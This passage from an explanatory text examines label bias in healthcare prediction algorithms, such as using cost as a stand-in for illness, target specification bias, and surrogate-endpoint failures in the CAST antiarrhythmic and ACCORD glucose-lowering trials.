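For a label such as yearly cost, $N$ is what a patient would cost if illness alone determined the bill. The gap is the effect of everything else on the bill. Eduardo (2026), in *From Data to Wisdom*, lists prices, access to care, insurance benefit design and administration. If the label is a diagnosis, the gap also depends on who gets tested and how clinics code the results. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes research in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury predicted stroke. These have little to do with stroke but are signs that a person uses a lot of health care.

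With enough data, a good algorithm's prediction from a patient's recorded characteristics $X$ approaches the average label among similar patients:

$$E[L\mid X]=E[N\mid X]+E[G\mid X].$$

If the gap is random noise, such as occasional typing errors in bills, its average is the same for everyone and it doesn't change the ranking. But if the gap varies with $X$, the algorithm predicts it along with the need.

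Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly cost. People in group B have more trouble getting care, so they cost $1,800 less than equally ill people in group A. The programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of $8,000 or more.

| Chronic conditions | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,200 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,200 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $8,200 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $10,200 |

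An algorithm that predicts all these costs exactly admits people in group A if they have at least four conditions, but people in group B only if they have at least five. In this example, a sicker patient never ranks below a healthier one because the shortfall is smaller than the cost of one condition. If the shortfall were $2,500, a group B patient with five conditions would cost $7,500 and rank below a group A patient with four.

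### Calibration to cost and calibration to need

Developers often check a model's calibration, meaning whether predicted and observed values agree among people with the same score. Let $R$ be the score. If it is calibrated to the label within each group $g$, then $E[L\mid R=r,g]=r$, and therefore

$$E[N\mid R=r,g]=r-E[G\mid R=r,g].$$

If two groups have the same score but different average gaps, the group with the lower gap has greater average need, by the difference between the gaps. In the example, the gap is zero in group A and −$1,800 in group B, so the same score corresponds to $1,800 more need in group B, or 0.9 of a condition. Patients have whole numbers of conditions, so the difference appears across ranges of scores. Everyone with a score from $8,000 to $9,999 has four conditions in group A and five in group B.

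A developer who compared predicted with actual costs, even separately for each group, would find no error. Mullainathan writes in *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms* that the commercial care-management algorithm was well calibrated by race for total cost, although Black patients used less care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from a mismeasured label is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. Developers usually test a model on records from the same source as the training data, so the test labels mismeasure need in the same way. Finding the problem requires a separate measure of need.

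Anyone who knew the gap could correct for it by adding $1,800 to every cost in group B. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) describes a way to estimate the true quantity when the gap is unknown. The method uses extra measurements that reflect the underlying condition but are not affected by the source of the reporting error. These may be hard to find in medical records, because a patient who has trouble seeing a doctor is likely to have fewer blood tests and scans as well as lower bills.

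### More data and more inputs

More data makes the prediction of $L$ more precise but does not remove $G$. Suppose an early version of the algorithm makes random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $1,500. A group B patient with four conditions, whose care will cost $6,200, then has about a 12 percent chance of scoring $8,000 or more by luck. As the developers improve the algorithm's cost predictions, that chance falls to zero, so the improvement does not help this patient. The early version isn't better overall, because its random errors also lead it to admit healthier people and turn away sicker ones.

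Adding more information about each patient can make the ranking worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, showed. Let $f_X$ be the best prediction of the label from the inputs $X$, and $f_{XZ}$ the best prediction when the developers add another input $Z$. The additional input changes the average squared error, measured against need, by

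$$E[(f_{XZ}-N)^2]-E[(f_X-N)^2]=E[\operatorname{Var}(f_{XZ}\mid X)]-2\,E[\operatorname{Cov}(f_{XZ},N\mid X)].$$

The first term on the right measures how much $Z$ moves the predictions among patients who are alike in $X$, and it is never negative. Adding $Z$ therefore reduces the error only if it tends to raise the prediction for patients with greater need by enough to outweigh that term. If it tends to raise the prediction for patients with lower need, the algorithm gets better at predicting the label and worse at predicting need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra inputs never make the prediction of need worse when the gap is independent noise.

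The paper's main example is predicting crime from arrests, but the same reasoning applies to medical bills. If two patients had equal bills last year and one lives far from any hospital, the distant patient is probably sicker, because it takes more illness to run up the same bill when care is hard to reach. But distance will also hold down that patient's bill next year. Using distance as an input may therefore make an algorithm's cost predictions more accurate while lowering the score of the patient who probably needs more care.

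Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the data from the audit of the care-management algorithm. They trained two models to predict cost. The larger one used 150 inputs covering current health, past spending and demographics, and the smaller one used only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of each model's top scorers had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model's top scorers included more of these high-need patients and more Black patients. Because they removed past spending and demographics together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

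### Leaving race out

If the gap differs by race, removing race from the inputs can correct the ranking. In the invented example, it would do so if the algorithm used only the number of conditions. Suppose half the patients with each number of conditions belong to group B. The algorithm would then predict $2,000 per condition minus $900. It would rank patients perfectly by need, even though every prediction would be wrong by $900.

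Suppose the algorithm also uses last year's bill. A patient with four conditions and a bill of $6,200 must be in group B, so the algorithm can again predict every cost exactly. Group B patients again need five conditions to qualify, even though group membership is not one of the algorithm's inputs.

If developers trained the algorithm to predict a better label, such as the number of conditions, information about the group could be useful because the algorithm could learn that a given bill means more illness in group B. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) similarly treats errors in the inputs as often easier to handle than errors in the label, and calls label errors perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

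Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how the harm from biased labels depends on how much a model's inputs reveal about a protected characteristic such as race or sex. (Their "proxies" are inputs that correlate with that characteristic, not stand-ins for an outcome.) They used seven datasets, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, and excluded the characteristic itself from the inputs. They then corrupted the disadvantaged group's training labels. With the X-rays, for example, they changed a fraction of women's labels from diseased to healthy, as missed diagnoses would. They tested the models against the original labels and compared how often each model detected disease in men and women who had it.

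With the original training labels, the detection rate on X-rays was 1 percentage point lower for women than for men. The difference grew to 9 points when the researchers changed 20 percent of the diseased women's labels, and to 48 points when they changed all of them. They also changed the labels of people who weren't White in a dataset for predicting employment. The corresponding difference there grew only from 5 to 9 points, and that increase could have been due to chance.

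Given one person from each group, a model could tell which was which 99.8 percent of the time from the X-rays, but only 68 percent of the time from the employment data, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Across all the datasets, the largest differences with fully corrupted labels occurred where the inputs revealed the group most clearly. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing inputs one at a time, the label errors did less damage. This is better evidence for their explanation than the comparison between datasets, which differ in many other ways.

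Ceccon and colleagues also found little benefit from adding people from the disadvantaged group to the training data. When 20 percent of that group's positive labels were wrong, leaving the group out gave a smaller difference in six of eight comparisons. They conclude that adding people without checking their labels can do more harm than good. The evidence of harm is weak, because in five of those six comparisons the reduction was smaller than its standard deviation. For the X-rays, including women still helped slightly.

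### Different mistakes with different remedies

Researchers use "label bias" for several mistakes that call for different remedies.

| Mistake | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the right target badly | A model predicts diabetes, but clinics never tested some of the people who have it | Test everyone, or a random sample |
| Predicting the wrong target | A model predicts cost when the programme wants to find the sickest patients | Train on a measure of illness |
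| Predicting risk when the decision needs expected benefit | A model finds the patients most likely to enter hospital, but the programme cannot prevent those admissions | Estimate how much the programme helps different patients |

Better record-keeping would help the diabetes model but not the cost model, because the bills used to train the cost model may already be accurate. Label choice bias is the error or unfairness that comes from training on cost when another label would serve the purpose better.

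The mistakes can also occur together. The number of recorded diagnoses is a more suitable target than cost, but it can miss illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) warns that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, so algorithms can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

### Target specification bias

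A model can rank patients wrongly even when its label accurately records the right event. In the 1990s the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues developed models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. His neural network predicted deaths well, but a rule-based algorithm trained on the same data learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors suggested that this was because hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used a model that had learned this pattern to decide whom to admit, it might have sent asthma patients home because earlier patients had survived with intensive treatment.

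Tal (2023) uses this case in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* to explain what he calls target specification bias. Decision makers often want a counterfactual quantity, which describes what would happen under conditions that did not hold. The doctors wanted to know each patient's risk of death if everyone received the same care, but the data recorded deaths under the care patients actually received.

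For patients with features $x$, the death rate in the records is an average over the kinds of care $i$ that they received:

$$P(\text{death}\mid x)=\sum_i P(\text{death}\mid x,i)\,P(i\mid x).$$

Suppose asthma patients have a 20 percent risk of death on an ordinary ward and a 5 percent risk in intensive care, while other patients have a 10 percent risk on the ward. If every asthma patient goes to intensive care and everyone else goes to the ward, the recorded death rates are 5 percent for asthma patients and 10 percent for the others. A model that predicts these rates perfectly ranks asthma patients as lower risk, although they would be twice as likely to die as the others if both groups were treated on the ward.

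More data from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because doctors would keep treating asthma patients differently. There is also no obviously better event to record, since death is what doctors want to prevent. Tal uses this point to distinguish target specification bias from the use of cost as a label for illness, since cost and illness are different kinds of thing. The same problem can affect diagnosis. A biopsy may detect skin cancer reliably, but Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so their early cancers may be missing from the data. Doctors want to know what diagnosis a patient would receive if the diagnostic process worked equally well for everyone.

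Tal suggests that developers learn from metrology, the science of measurement. Scientists define the second using a caesium atom free from all outside disturbance, a condition no laboratory can produce. So they estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal. For example, they vary the density of the atoms and calculate what the frequency would be at zero density. Tal wants developers to state which conditions should be equal between patients, investigate how the records depart from those conditions, and report how accurately a model predicts the quantity doctors want, with a margin of uncertainty.

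This is harder in a hospital than in a laboratory, where scientists can change the density of caesium atoms. Doctors cannot withhold intensive care from asthma patients to improve a dataset. If every asthma patient went to intensive care, the records would not show how they would fare on a ward, and developers would have to rely on other studies or medical knowledge. Someone must also decide what to hold equal. Tal points out that it would make little sense to allocate care to children with asthma according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults. He adds that patients, doctors and insurers may want different definitions of the target.

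### Risk and expected benefit

Even if doctors knew every patient's risk under equal care, they would not necessarily know whom to treat. For a programme meant to prevent hospital admissions, the expected benefit for patients with features $x$ is

$$b(x)=P(\text{admission}\mid x,\text{no programme})-P(\text{admission}\mid x,\text{programme}).$$

A risk model estimates at most a patient's probability of admission without the programme. Suppose the programme has 100 places, which could go to people with advanced heart failure, whose risk of admission would fall from 60 to 58 percent, or to people with poorly controlled asthma, whose risk would fall from 30 to 15 percent. Ranking by risk would fill the programme with heart failure patients and prevent about 2 admissions, while giving the places to the asthma patients would prevent about 15.

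Ranking by risk gives the right order if the programme reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. If it prevented a quarter of admissions in both groups, the risk would fall by 15 percentage points for the heart failure patients and 7.5 for the asthma patients. Risk is therefore a reasonable guide when the relative effect is fairly constant, but not when the sickest patients are also the hardest to help. In a mathematical model by Liu, Barocas, Kleinberg and Levy, as summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, predicting outcomes alone rarely leads to the most effective policy, partly because each person often has many possible interventions.

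Records of who later entered hospital are not enough to estimate the programme's benefit, because no patient both joins it and goes without it. If more people qualify than the programme can take, its managers could assign some places at random and compare admissions between those who got a place and those who did not. They would need enough patients to make this comparison separately for heart failure and asthma, because an overall average would not show which group to favour.

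## The CAST trial of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, the ventricles (the heart's main pumping chambers) often produce extra beats. Survivors who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly, usually because a fast or chaotic rhythm stops the heart from pumping. In the 1980s many cardiologists gave survivors drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting this to save lives. In 1987 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether it did. Less than two years later, the investigators stopped two of the three drugs because patients taking them were dying at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

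### The case for suppressing extra beats

Doctors first tried to suppress arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms) in the hours after a heart attack, using the local anaesthetic lidocaine. DeSilva (1981) traces the drug's acceptance to a study with no comparison group. Doctors in that study treated "warning" arrhythmias, such as frequent extra beats, and none of their patients went into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. DeSilva pooled six trials and concluded that lidocaine did prevent fibrillation.

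In 1988 researchers combined 14 randomised trials of lidocaine. The drug lowered the odds of fibrillation by about a third, but the odds of early death were about a third higher among patients who received it. The difference in deaths could have been due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 95 percent increase.

According to the registry entry *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, 8 to 15 percent of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within a year, about half of them suddenly. Before CAST, only beta-blockers had reduced deaths when given long-term, and they have many effects besides suppressing arrhythmias. No trial of any other antiarrhythmic drug had shown a significant benefit. CAST's planners thought this might be because the trials were small, did not select patients with frequent extra heartbeats,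 or used the wrong drugs or doses. Their pilot study of about 500 patients was too small to show an effect on deaths, but it showed that a larger trial was feasible.

Many doctors were already prescribing the drugs. In a survey of 1,000 American cardiologists, 252 replied. About half of those used antiarrhythmic drugs in patients like the ones in CAST, most often starting with beta-blockers. According to *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide by April 1989. The FDA had approved the two drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but not for arrhythmias without symptoms.

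Doctors knew that these drugs could also cause arrhythmias. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985) reported that 98 percent of the 65 cardiologists who answered a survey had seen an antiarrhythmic drug make a patient's arrhythmia worse. Maloney complains that advertisements in medical journals played down this risk.

An earlier trial, unpublished at the time, had also suggested that such drugs could be dangerous. In an article for the James Lind Library, *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (2015), the British cardiologist John Hampton describes a 1980 trial of lorcainide, a drug from the same class as encainide and flecainide. He and his colleagues gave lorcainide or a placebo to 95 patients who had just had a heart attack. Lorcainide reduced serious arrhythmias, but 9 of the 48 patients taking it died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. If the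 drug had no effect on survival, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2 percent of the time.

Hampton and his colleagues had designed the trial to measure arrhythmias. They saw no pattern in the causes of death and put the difference in deaths down to chance, but lorcainide probably killed people. Several journals rejected their paper, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results were not published until 1993. Judging drugs by their effect on arrhythmias had also led the group, some time earlier, to lose interest in beta-blockers, which save lives but had little or no effect on arrhythmias after a heart attack.

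### Randomising patients whose arrhythmia had already improved

CAST enrolled patients six days to two years after a heart attack. They had to have mild symptoms or none, and at least six extra beats an hour on a Holter monitor, a portable recorder of the heart's electrical activity.

The investigators began with an open-label titration phase, in which doctors and patients knew which drug the patient was taking, to find a drug and dose that suppressed each patient's extra beats. In the later stage of the trial, suppression meant eliminating 80 percent of single extra beats or 90 percent of short runs of them, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). By 30 March 1989 the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients and achieved suppression in 1,727 (75 percent). Only these patients were then randomly assigned to an active drug or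 a placebo.

Every patient who entered the CAST comparison had already improved on the surrogate, because a drug had apparently suppressed their extra heartbeats. The investigators then compared continuing the drug with withdrawing it. If the drug failed to reduce deaths, its defenders would find it much harder than usual to argue that it had not suppressed the arrhythmia in enough patients. If suppressing extra beats prevents sudden death, these patients should have benefited.

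The titration phase also makes it less likely that the surrogate paradox in CAST arose as it did in the invented 80/20 example, where the treatment killed people by making the surrogate worse in a minority. A patient whose extra beats increased on every drug would not have qualified for randomisation.

The screening was imperfect, though. Extra beats vary from day to day, so a patient recruited after an unusually bad day may have fewer on the next recording even if the drug does nothing. Even when a drug did suppress extra beats at the start, it may not have done so ten months later.

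Patients who respond to a drug may also differ from those who don't. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that deaths from arrhythmia in the placebo group were as rare as in earlier trials of heart attack survivors who had no ventricular arrhythmia, possibly because extra beats are easier to suppress in people with healthier hearts. If so, a doctor who saw that patients with suppressed arrhythmias lived longer could easily have credited the drug.

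### Deaths on encainide, flecainide and moricizine

The CAST *Preliminary report* (1989) covered an average of ten months of follow-up. Among 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 33 had died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 3.6 (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 8.5). Counting deaths from any cause, 56 patients on the drugs and 22 on placebo had died, a relative risk of 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5). The drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 patients treated.

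An independent monitoring board reviewed these results in April 1989, and the investigators stopped both drugs that month. Pratt and Moye write that the drugs' earlier safety records, from more than 3,000 patients, gave no sign of so serious a danger. The danger would have been hard to see without a placebo group, because the death rate on the drugs, 7.7 percent in ten months or about 9 percent a year, was within the range that CAST's planners expected for heart attack survivors in general.

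Echt, Liebson and colleagues published the final report, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, in 1991. Its abstract, which the Heart Rhythm Society reproduces in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, divides the deaths by cause.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
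| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The two groups did not differ in non-fatal events, including fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and new arrhythmias serious enough to end treatment. Investigators who looked only at survivors would therefore have found no harm.

The third drug, moricizine, had not shown significant harm by 1989, so the investigators continued testing it in a revised trial called CAST-II. They tried to recruit patients at higher risk, partly by requiring a heart attack within the previous 4 to 90 days. They also compared moricizine with placebo or no treatment during the first 14 days. In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 in the other group.

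The original CAST had no comparison group during titration, so its investigators could not have recognised an early excess of deaths like this one. Any deaths during that phase are missing from the comparison of encainide and flecainide with placebo, which may understate the harm. In the long-term part of CAST-II, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of arrhythmia, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The investigators stopped CAST-II in August 1991 because of the early deaths and because they calculated a less than 8 percent chance of finding a survival benefit if they continued.

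### Why suppression did not save lives

Echt and colleagues wrote in 1991 that the mechanisms behind the extra deaths were unknown. The leading explanation since then is that the drugs are most dangerous when part of the heart muscle is short of blood (ischaemia). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) explains that flecainide blocks the channels through which sodium enters heart cells, which slows the electrical signal that triggers each beat. In ischaemic muscle the signal already travels slowly and unevenly. If the drug slows it further, the signal can loop back and re-excite muscle that has just recovered, which can start a fatal arrhythmia.

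Experiments in dogs support this. According to *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, flecainide provoked arrhythmias during acute ischaemia at concentrations that patients normally reach in treatment. In dogs with healed heart attacks, it took about 20 times as much. The dogs with acute ischaemia usually developed fibrillation, while those with healed damage tended to develop a fast but more regular rhythm.

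The explanation also fits several features of the trial. Pratt and Moye note that the extra deaths occurred throughout follow-up, whereas doctors had expected drug-induced arrhythmias to appear soon after treatment began. Deaths would be spread out like this if the drug was relatively safe until the patient's next episode of ischaemia. Later analyses of CAST found that the drugs were especially dangerous for patients who had had a non-Q-wave heart attack, a type that often leaves living muscle with a poor blood supply. Eleven patients on the drugs died of a new heart attack with shock (a collapse in blood flow), compared with 3 on placebo. Flecainide weakens the heart's contractions, which may have made those heart attacks harder to survive. All of this evidence is indirect because CAST was not designed to identify the mechanism.

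CAST best fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law. A damaged heart may cause both extra beats and sudden death, in which case suppressing the beats would leave the damage in place. That would explain why the drugs didn't help, but not why the death rate more than doubled. The drugs must also have harmed patients in some other way, a possibility that Fleming and DeMets included in their diagrams of surrogate failure.

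CAST cannot show how much each of these contributed. Suppression might have prevented some deaths while the drugs caused many more, or it might have prevented none. In the placebo group, patients with more extra beats were no more likely to die than those with fewer, which suggests that the beats mattered less than doctors had thought. This evidence is weak, because only 26 of these patients died and all of them had at least six extra beats an hour at the start. It is therefore also unclear whether CAST is a surrogate paradox in the strict causal sense, which requires that suppression itself be beneficial on average.

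### How practice changed

After the results came out, the FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors to use encainide and flecainide only for immediately life-threatening arrhythmias, and asked them to contact everyone taking either drug. Maloney describes the anger of doctors who heard the news at the same time as their frightened patients, months before the scientific report appeared. The government agencies believed that informing doctors first would have taken several months and might have led to more deaths.

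Sales of encainide, flecainide and similar drugs fell by 75 percent after CAST, as Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) found in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*. Sales of all class I drugs, a broader group that includes older drugs CAST did not test, such as quinidine, fell by only 12 percent in the following year. *Effects of prophylactic antiarrhythmic drug therapy in acute myocardial infarction* (1993) combined 51 trials of class I drugs and counted 660 deaths among 11,712 treated patients and 571 among 11,517 in the comparison groups. The odds of death were 14 percent higher with treatment, with a 95 percent interval of 1 to 28 percent higher. The average harm was much smaller than in CAST, but the trials still gave no sign that these drugs saved lives.

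### How many people the drugs killed

The journalist Thomas Moore argued in his book *Deadly Medicine* (1995) that antiarrhythmic drugs had killed more than 50,000 people during two years when CAST was recruiting patients. *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, from Testing Treatments, repeats an estimate that the drugs caused tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States at the peak of their use, and compares that number with American combat deaths in Vietnam.

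Any such figure applies a risk measured in trials to people outside them. If all 200,000 Americans taking encainide or flecainide had faced the same extra risk as the patients in CAST, 4.6 percentage points over ten months, the two drugs would have caused about 11,000 deaths a year. But some people took them for arrhythmias that begin in the upper chambers of the heart, and others had never had a heart attack, so their extra risk may have been much lower. Moore's figure covers antiarrhythmic drugs in general, so it also depends on how dangerous the older ones were.

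Anderson and colleagues tested Moore's claim against national death rates. Deaths from coronary artery disease fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales of the new drugs peaked, and to 103 in 1990, after sales had collapsed. They calculated that even 6,000 extra deaths a year would have caused a detectable break in this trend, and they found no such break.

Their argument is stronger against a sudden wave of deaths from the new drugs than against a steady number of deaths from the whole class. Total class I sales were falling by 3 to 4 percent a year before CAST, so the new drugs seem mostly to have replaced older ones. If the older drugs were killing patients at a similar rate, the switch would not have changed the national figures. The analysis also assumes that coronary deaths would otherwise have fallen in a straight line, although prevention and treatment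 were changing throughout the decade.

### Other drugs and other patients

The danger found in CAST does not extend to every drug that affects heart rhythm after a heart attack. In the 1993 overview, beta-blockers reduced the odds of death by 19 percent across 55 trials. Amiodarone, which acts mainly by a different mechanism from the CAST drugs, reduced them by 29 percent across eight trials. The amiodarone estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 3 to 49 percent, because those trials recorded only 178 deaths.

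CAST also does not settle whether flecainide is safe for other patients. The *Preliminary report* called this unknown. Doctors still prescribe flecainide for atrial fibrillation, a common arrhythmia of the upper chambers, in people without structural heart disease. Guidelines advise against it for many kinds of heart disease that CAST did not study, and Karakasis and colleagues argue that this goes beyond the evidence. They point out that more than a third of CAST patients had received no treatment to restore blood flow to the heart, and that going without such treatment is far less common today.

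Recent studies offer some support for a narrower restriction. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias in Structural Heart Disease Patients* (Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of patients with atrial fibrillation and stable coronary disease. Over three years, 9.1 percent of those on flecainide died, compared with 19.3 percent of those on amiodarone or sotalol. But doctors chose which drug each patient received, and after CAST they had good reason not to give flecainide to their sickest patients. A larger study found no overall excess of deaths with flecainide and related drugs. Among patients with obstructed coronary arteries, however, those drugs were associated with worse event-free survival than sotalol (hazard ratio 3.8, 1.67 to 8.67).

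## The ACCORD trial of intensive glucose lowering

HbA1c had a stronger case as a surrogate than extra heartbeats did. By 1998 the UK Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS), a trial in people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, had shown that lowering glucose protects the small blood vessels, including those of the eyes and kidneys. But it was still unclear whether lowering glucose would prevent heart attacks and strokes. Cardiovascular disease accounts for about half of the deaths that diabetes causes, according to *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* (Ferhatbegović, Bećirović and colleagues, 2026).

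The Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes (ACCORD) trial began testing intensive glucose lowering in 2001. In February 2008 the investigators stopped the intensive treatment because more patients were dying on it than on standard treatment.

### Why doctors expected fewer heart attacks

People with diabetes are two to five times as likely as others to have cardiovascular disease, and the risk rises steadily with glucose, even below the level at which doctors diagnose diabetes. Landman, van Hateren and colleagues (2010) cite estimates that each 1-point reduction in HbA1c, say from 8 to 7 percent, is associated with 14 percent fewer heart attacks, 12 percent fewer strokes and 14 percent fewer deaths. The two groups in ACCORD ended up with HbA1c levels 1.1 points apart. If the estimates described the effect of treatment, that difference would prevent about 15 percent of heart attacks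 and deaths. The investigators had recruited enough patients for an 89 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent reduction in the main outcome.

The estimates came from comparing people with different glucose levels, who also differ in other ways. In *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?*, Hoogwerf (2008) asks whether glucose itself causes harm or just "runs in bad company" with obesity, high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats. He was an ACCORD investigator and was about to join the drug company Eli Lilly.

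Some earlier trials had given reasons to worry about glucose lowering. In one from the 1970s, patients taking the glucose-lowering drug tolbutamide had cardiovascular events and deaths at about twice the rate of patients on placebo. In a study of 153 American veterans, intensive treatment lowered HbA1c by 2 percentage points more than conventional treatment, but the annual death rate was 29 per 1,000 with intensive treatment and 18 per 1,000 with conventional treatment. These trials were small by later standards, and Hoogwerf recalls that most people expected ACCORD to show a modest benefit or, at worst, none.

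### Randomising a target

The investigators enrolled 10,251 people at 77 clinics in the United States and Canada. Their average age was 62, and they had typically had diabetes for ten years. About a third had had a cardiovascular event such as a heart attack, and the others had early signs of cardiovascular disease or several risk factors for it. Their median HbA1c was 8.1 percent. The investigators excluded people who had recently had serious hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose).

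ACCORD researchers randomly assigned 5,128 people to a target HbA1c below 6.0 percent, which is in the normal range, and 5,123 to a target of 7.0 to 7.9 percent. Doctors could use any combination of approved glucose-lowering drugs. They adjusted treatment every two months in the intensive group and every four months in the standard group. Patients in the intensive group also tested their own glucose more often, up to eight times a day. In the standard group, doctors reduced treatment if HbA1c stayed below 7 percent, according to a later reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*.

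ACCORD was also a factorial trial, meaning it tested more than one treatment in the same people. The investigators randomly assigned 4,733 participants to a stricter or a looser blood-pressure target. They gave the other 5,518 a statin to lower cholesterol, plus either a second lipid drug called fenofibrate or a placebo. Nearly equal numbers in the two glucose groups received each treatment, so these treatments are unlikely to explain a difference in deaths between the groups.

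ACCORD compared two treatment strategies, whereas CAST had compared particular drugs with placebo. Besides a lower HbA1c target, patients in the intensive group had more drugs, appointments, blood tests and weight gain. Because investigators cannot randomise the HbA1c a patient reaches, only the target, the trial can show whether the whole strategy helped but not whether a lower HbA1c was responsible for the result.

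### Fewer heart attacks and more deaths

Intensive treatment lowered the surrogate, HbA1c. Within a year, the median had fallen to 6.4 percent in the intensive group and 7.5 percent in the standard group, and it stayed near those levels. More than half of the intensive group still missed the target of 6.0 percent.

The main outcome was the first occurrence of a non-fatal heart attack, a non-fatal stroke or death from cardiovascular causes. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reported the results after an average of 3.5 years of follow-up. Hoogwerf gives the figures for heart attacks.

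| | Intensive (5,128 people) | Standard (5,123 people) | Hazard ratio (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | 352 | 371 | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 186 | 235 | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.92) |
| Death from any cause | 257 | 203 | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) |

The prediction from observational studies was about right for non-fatal heart attacks. If it had also been right for deaths, about 172 people in the intensive group would have died, but 257 did. For every 100 people treated intensively rather than conventionally, about one fewer had a non-fatal heart attack and about one more died.

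The main outcome counts a non-fatal heart attack and a cardiovascular death equally, so the drop in non-fatal heart attacks offset the rise in cardiovascular deaths. A reader who looked only at this outcome might conclude that intensive treatment was harmless and perhaps slightly helpful.

A shift from non-fatal to fatal heart attacks could explain only part of the reduction in non-fatal ones. The intensive group had 49 fewer non-fatal heart attacks. It also had 6 more deaths that the investigators attributed to a heart attack, and 19 more that were unexpected or that they presumed were cardiovascular. Even if all 25 were heart attacks that would otherwise have been non-fatal, about half of the reduction would remain.

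Most of the extra deaths were cardiovascular. Hoogwerf's table lists 135 cardiovascular deaths in the intensive group and 94 in the standard group, while deaths from cancer were almost equal, at 65 and 63. (A later paper by the investigators gives 109 cardiovascular deaths in the standard group, but only 94 adds up with the other causes to the total of 203.)

The evidence of harm in ACCORD is weaker than in CAST, where the death rate more than doubled. ACCORD's confidence interval for deaths only just excludes no difference. Death rates were equal for the first two years, but in the third year the rate in the intensive group was twice that in the standard group. A two-year trial would have found a large improvement in HbA1c and no sign of extra deaths.

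Severe hypoglycaemia was more common with intensive treatment from the start. Miller, Bonds and colleagues (2010) report in *The effects of baseline characteristics, glycaemia treatment approach, and glycated haemoglobin concentration* that 16.2 percent of the intensive group had at least one episode that required another person's help, compared with 5.1 percent of the standard group. Weight gain of more than 10 kilograms was also more common in the intensive group.

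### Eyes, kidneys and later follow-up

HbA1c was a better guide to eye disease. *Effects of Medical Therapies on Retinopathy Progression in Type 2 Diabetes*, a 2010 paper from the ACCORD investigators, reports that among 2,856 participants, diabetic retinopathy (damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye) had progressed after four years in 7.3 percent of the intensive group and 10.4 percent of the standard group. Intensive treatment therefore prevented progression in about one person in 32, though worsening retinopathy does not always lead to loss of sight.

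The kidney results are less encouraging. Intensive treatment lowered the rate of microalbuminuria, a small leak of protein into the urine and an early sign of kidney damage. But *Intensive glycemic control and kidney disease risk* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from 9,848 participants and found no clear effect on kidney failure (hazard ratio 0.94, 0.74 to 1.18) or on a 40 percent loss of kidney function (1.02, 0.93 to 1.11). Microalbuminuria is a surrogate for these later problems. Kidney failure can take many years to develop, however, so the trial may have been too short to show a benefit.

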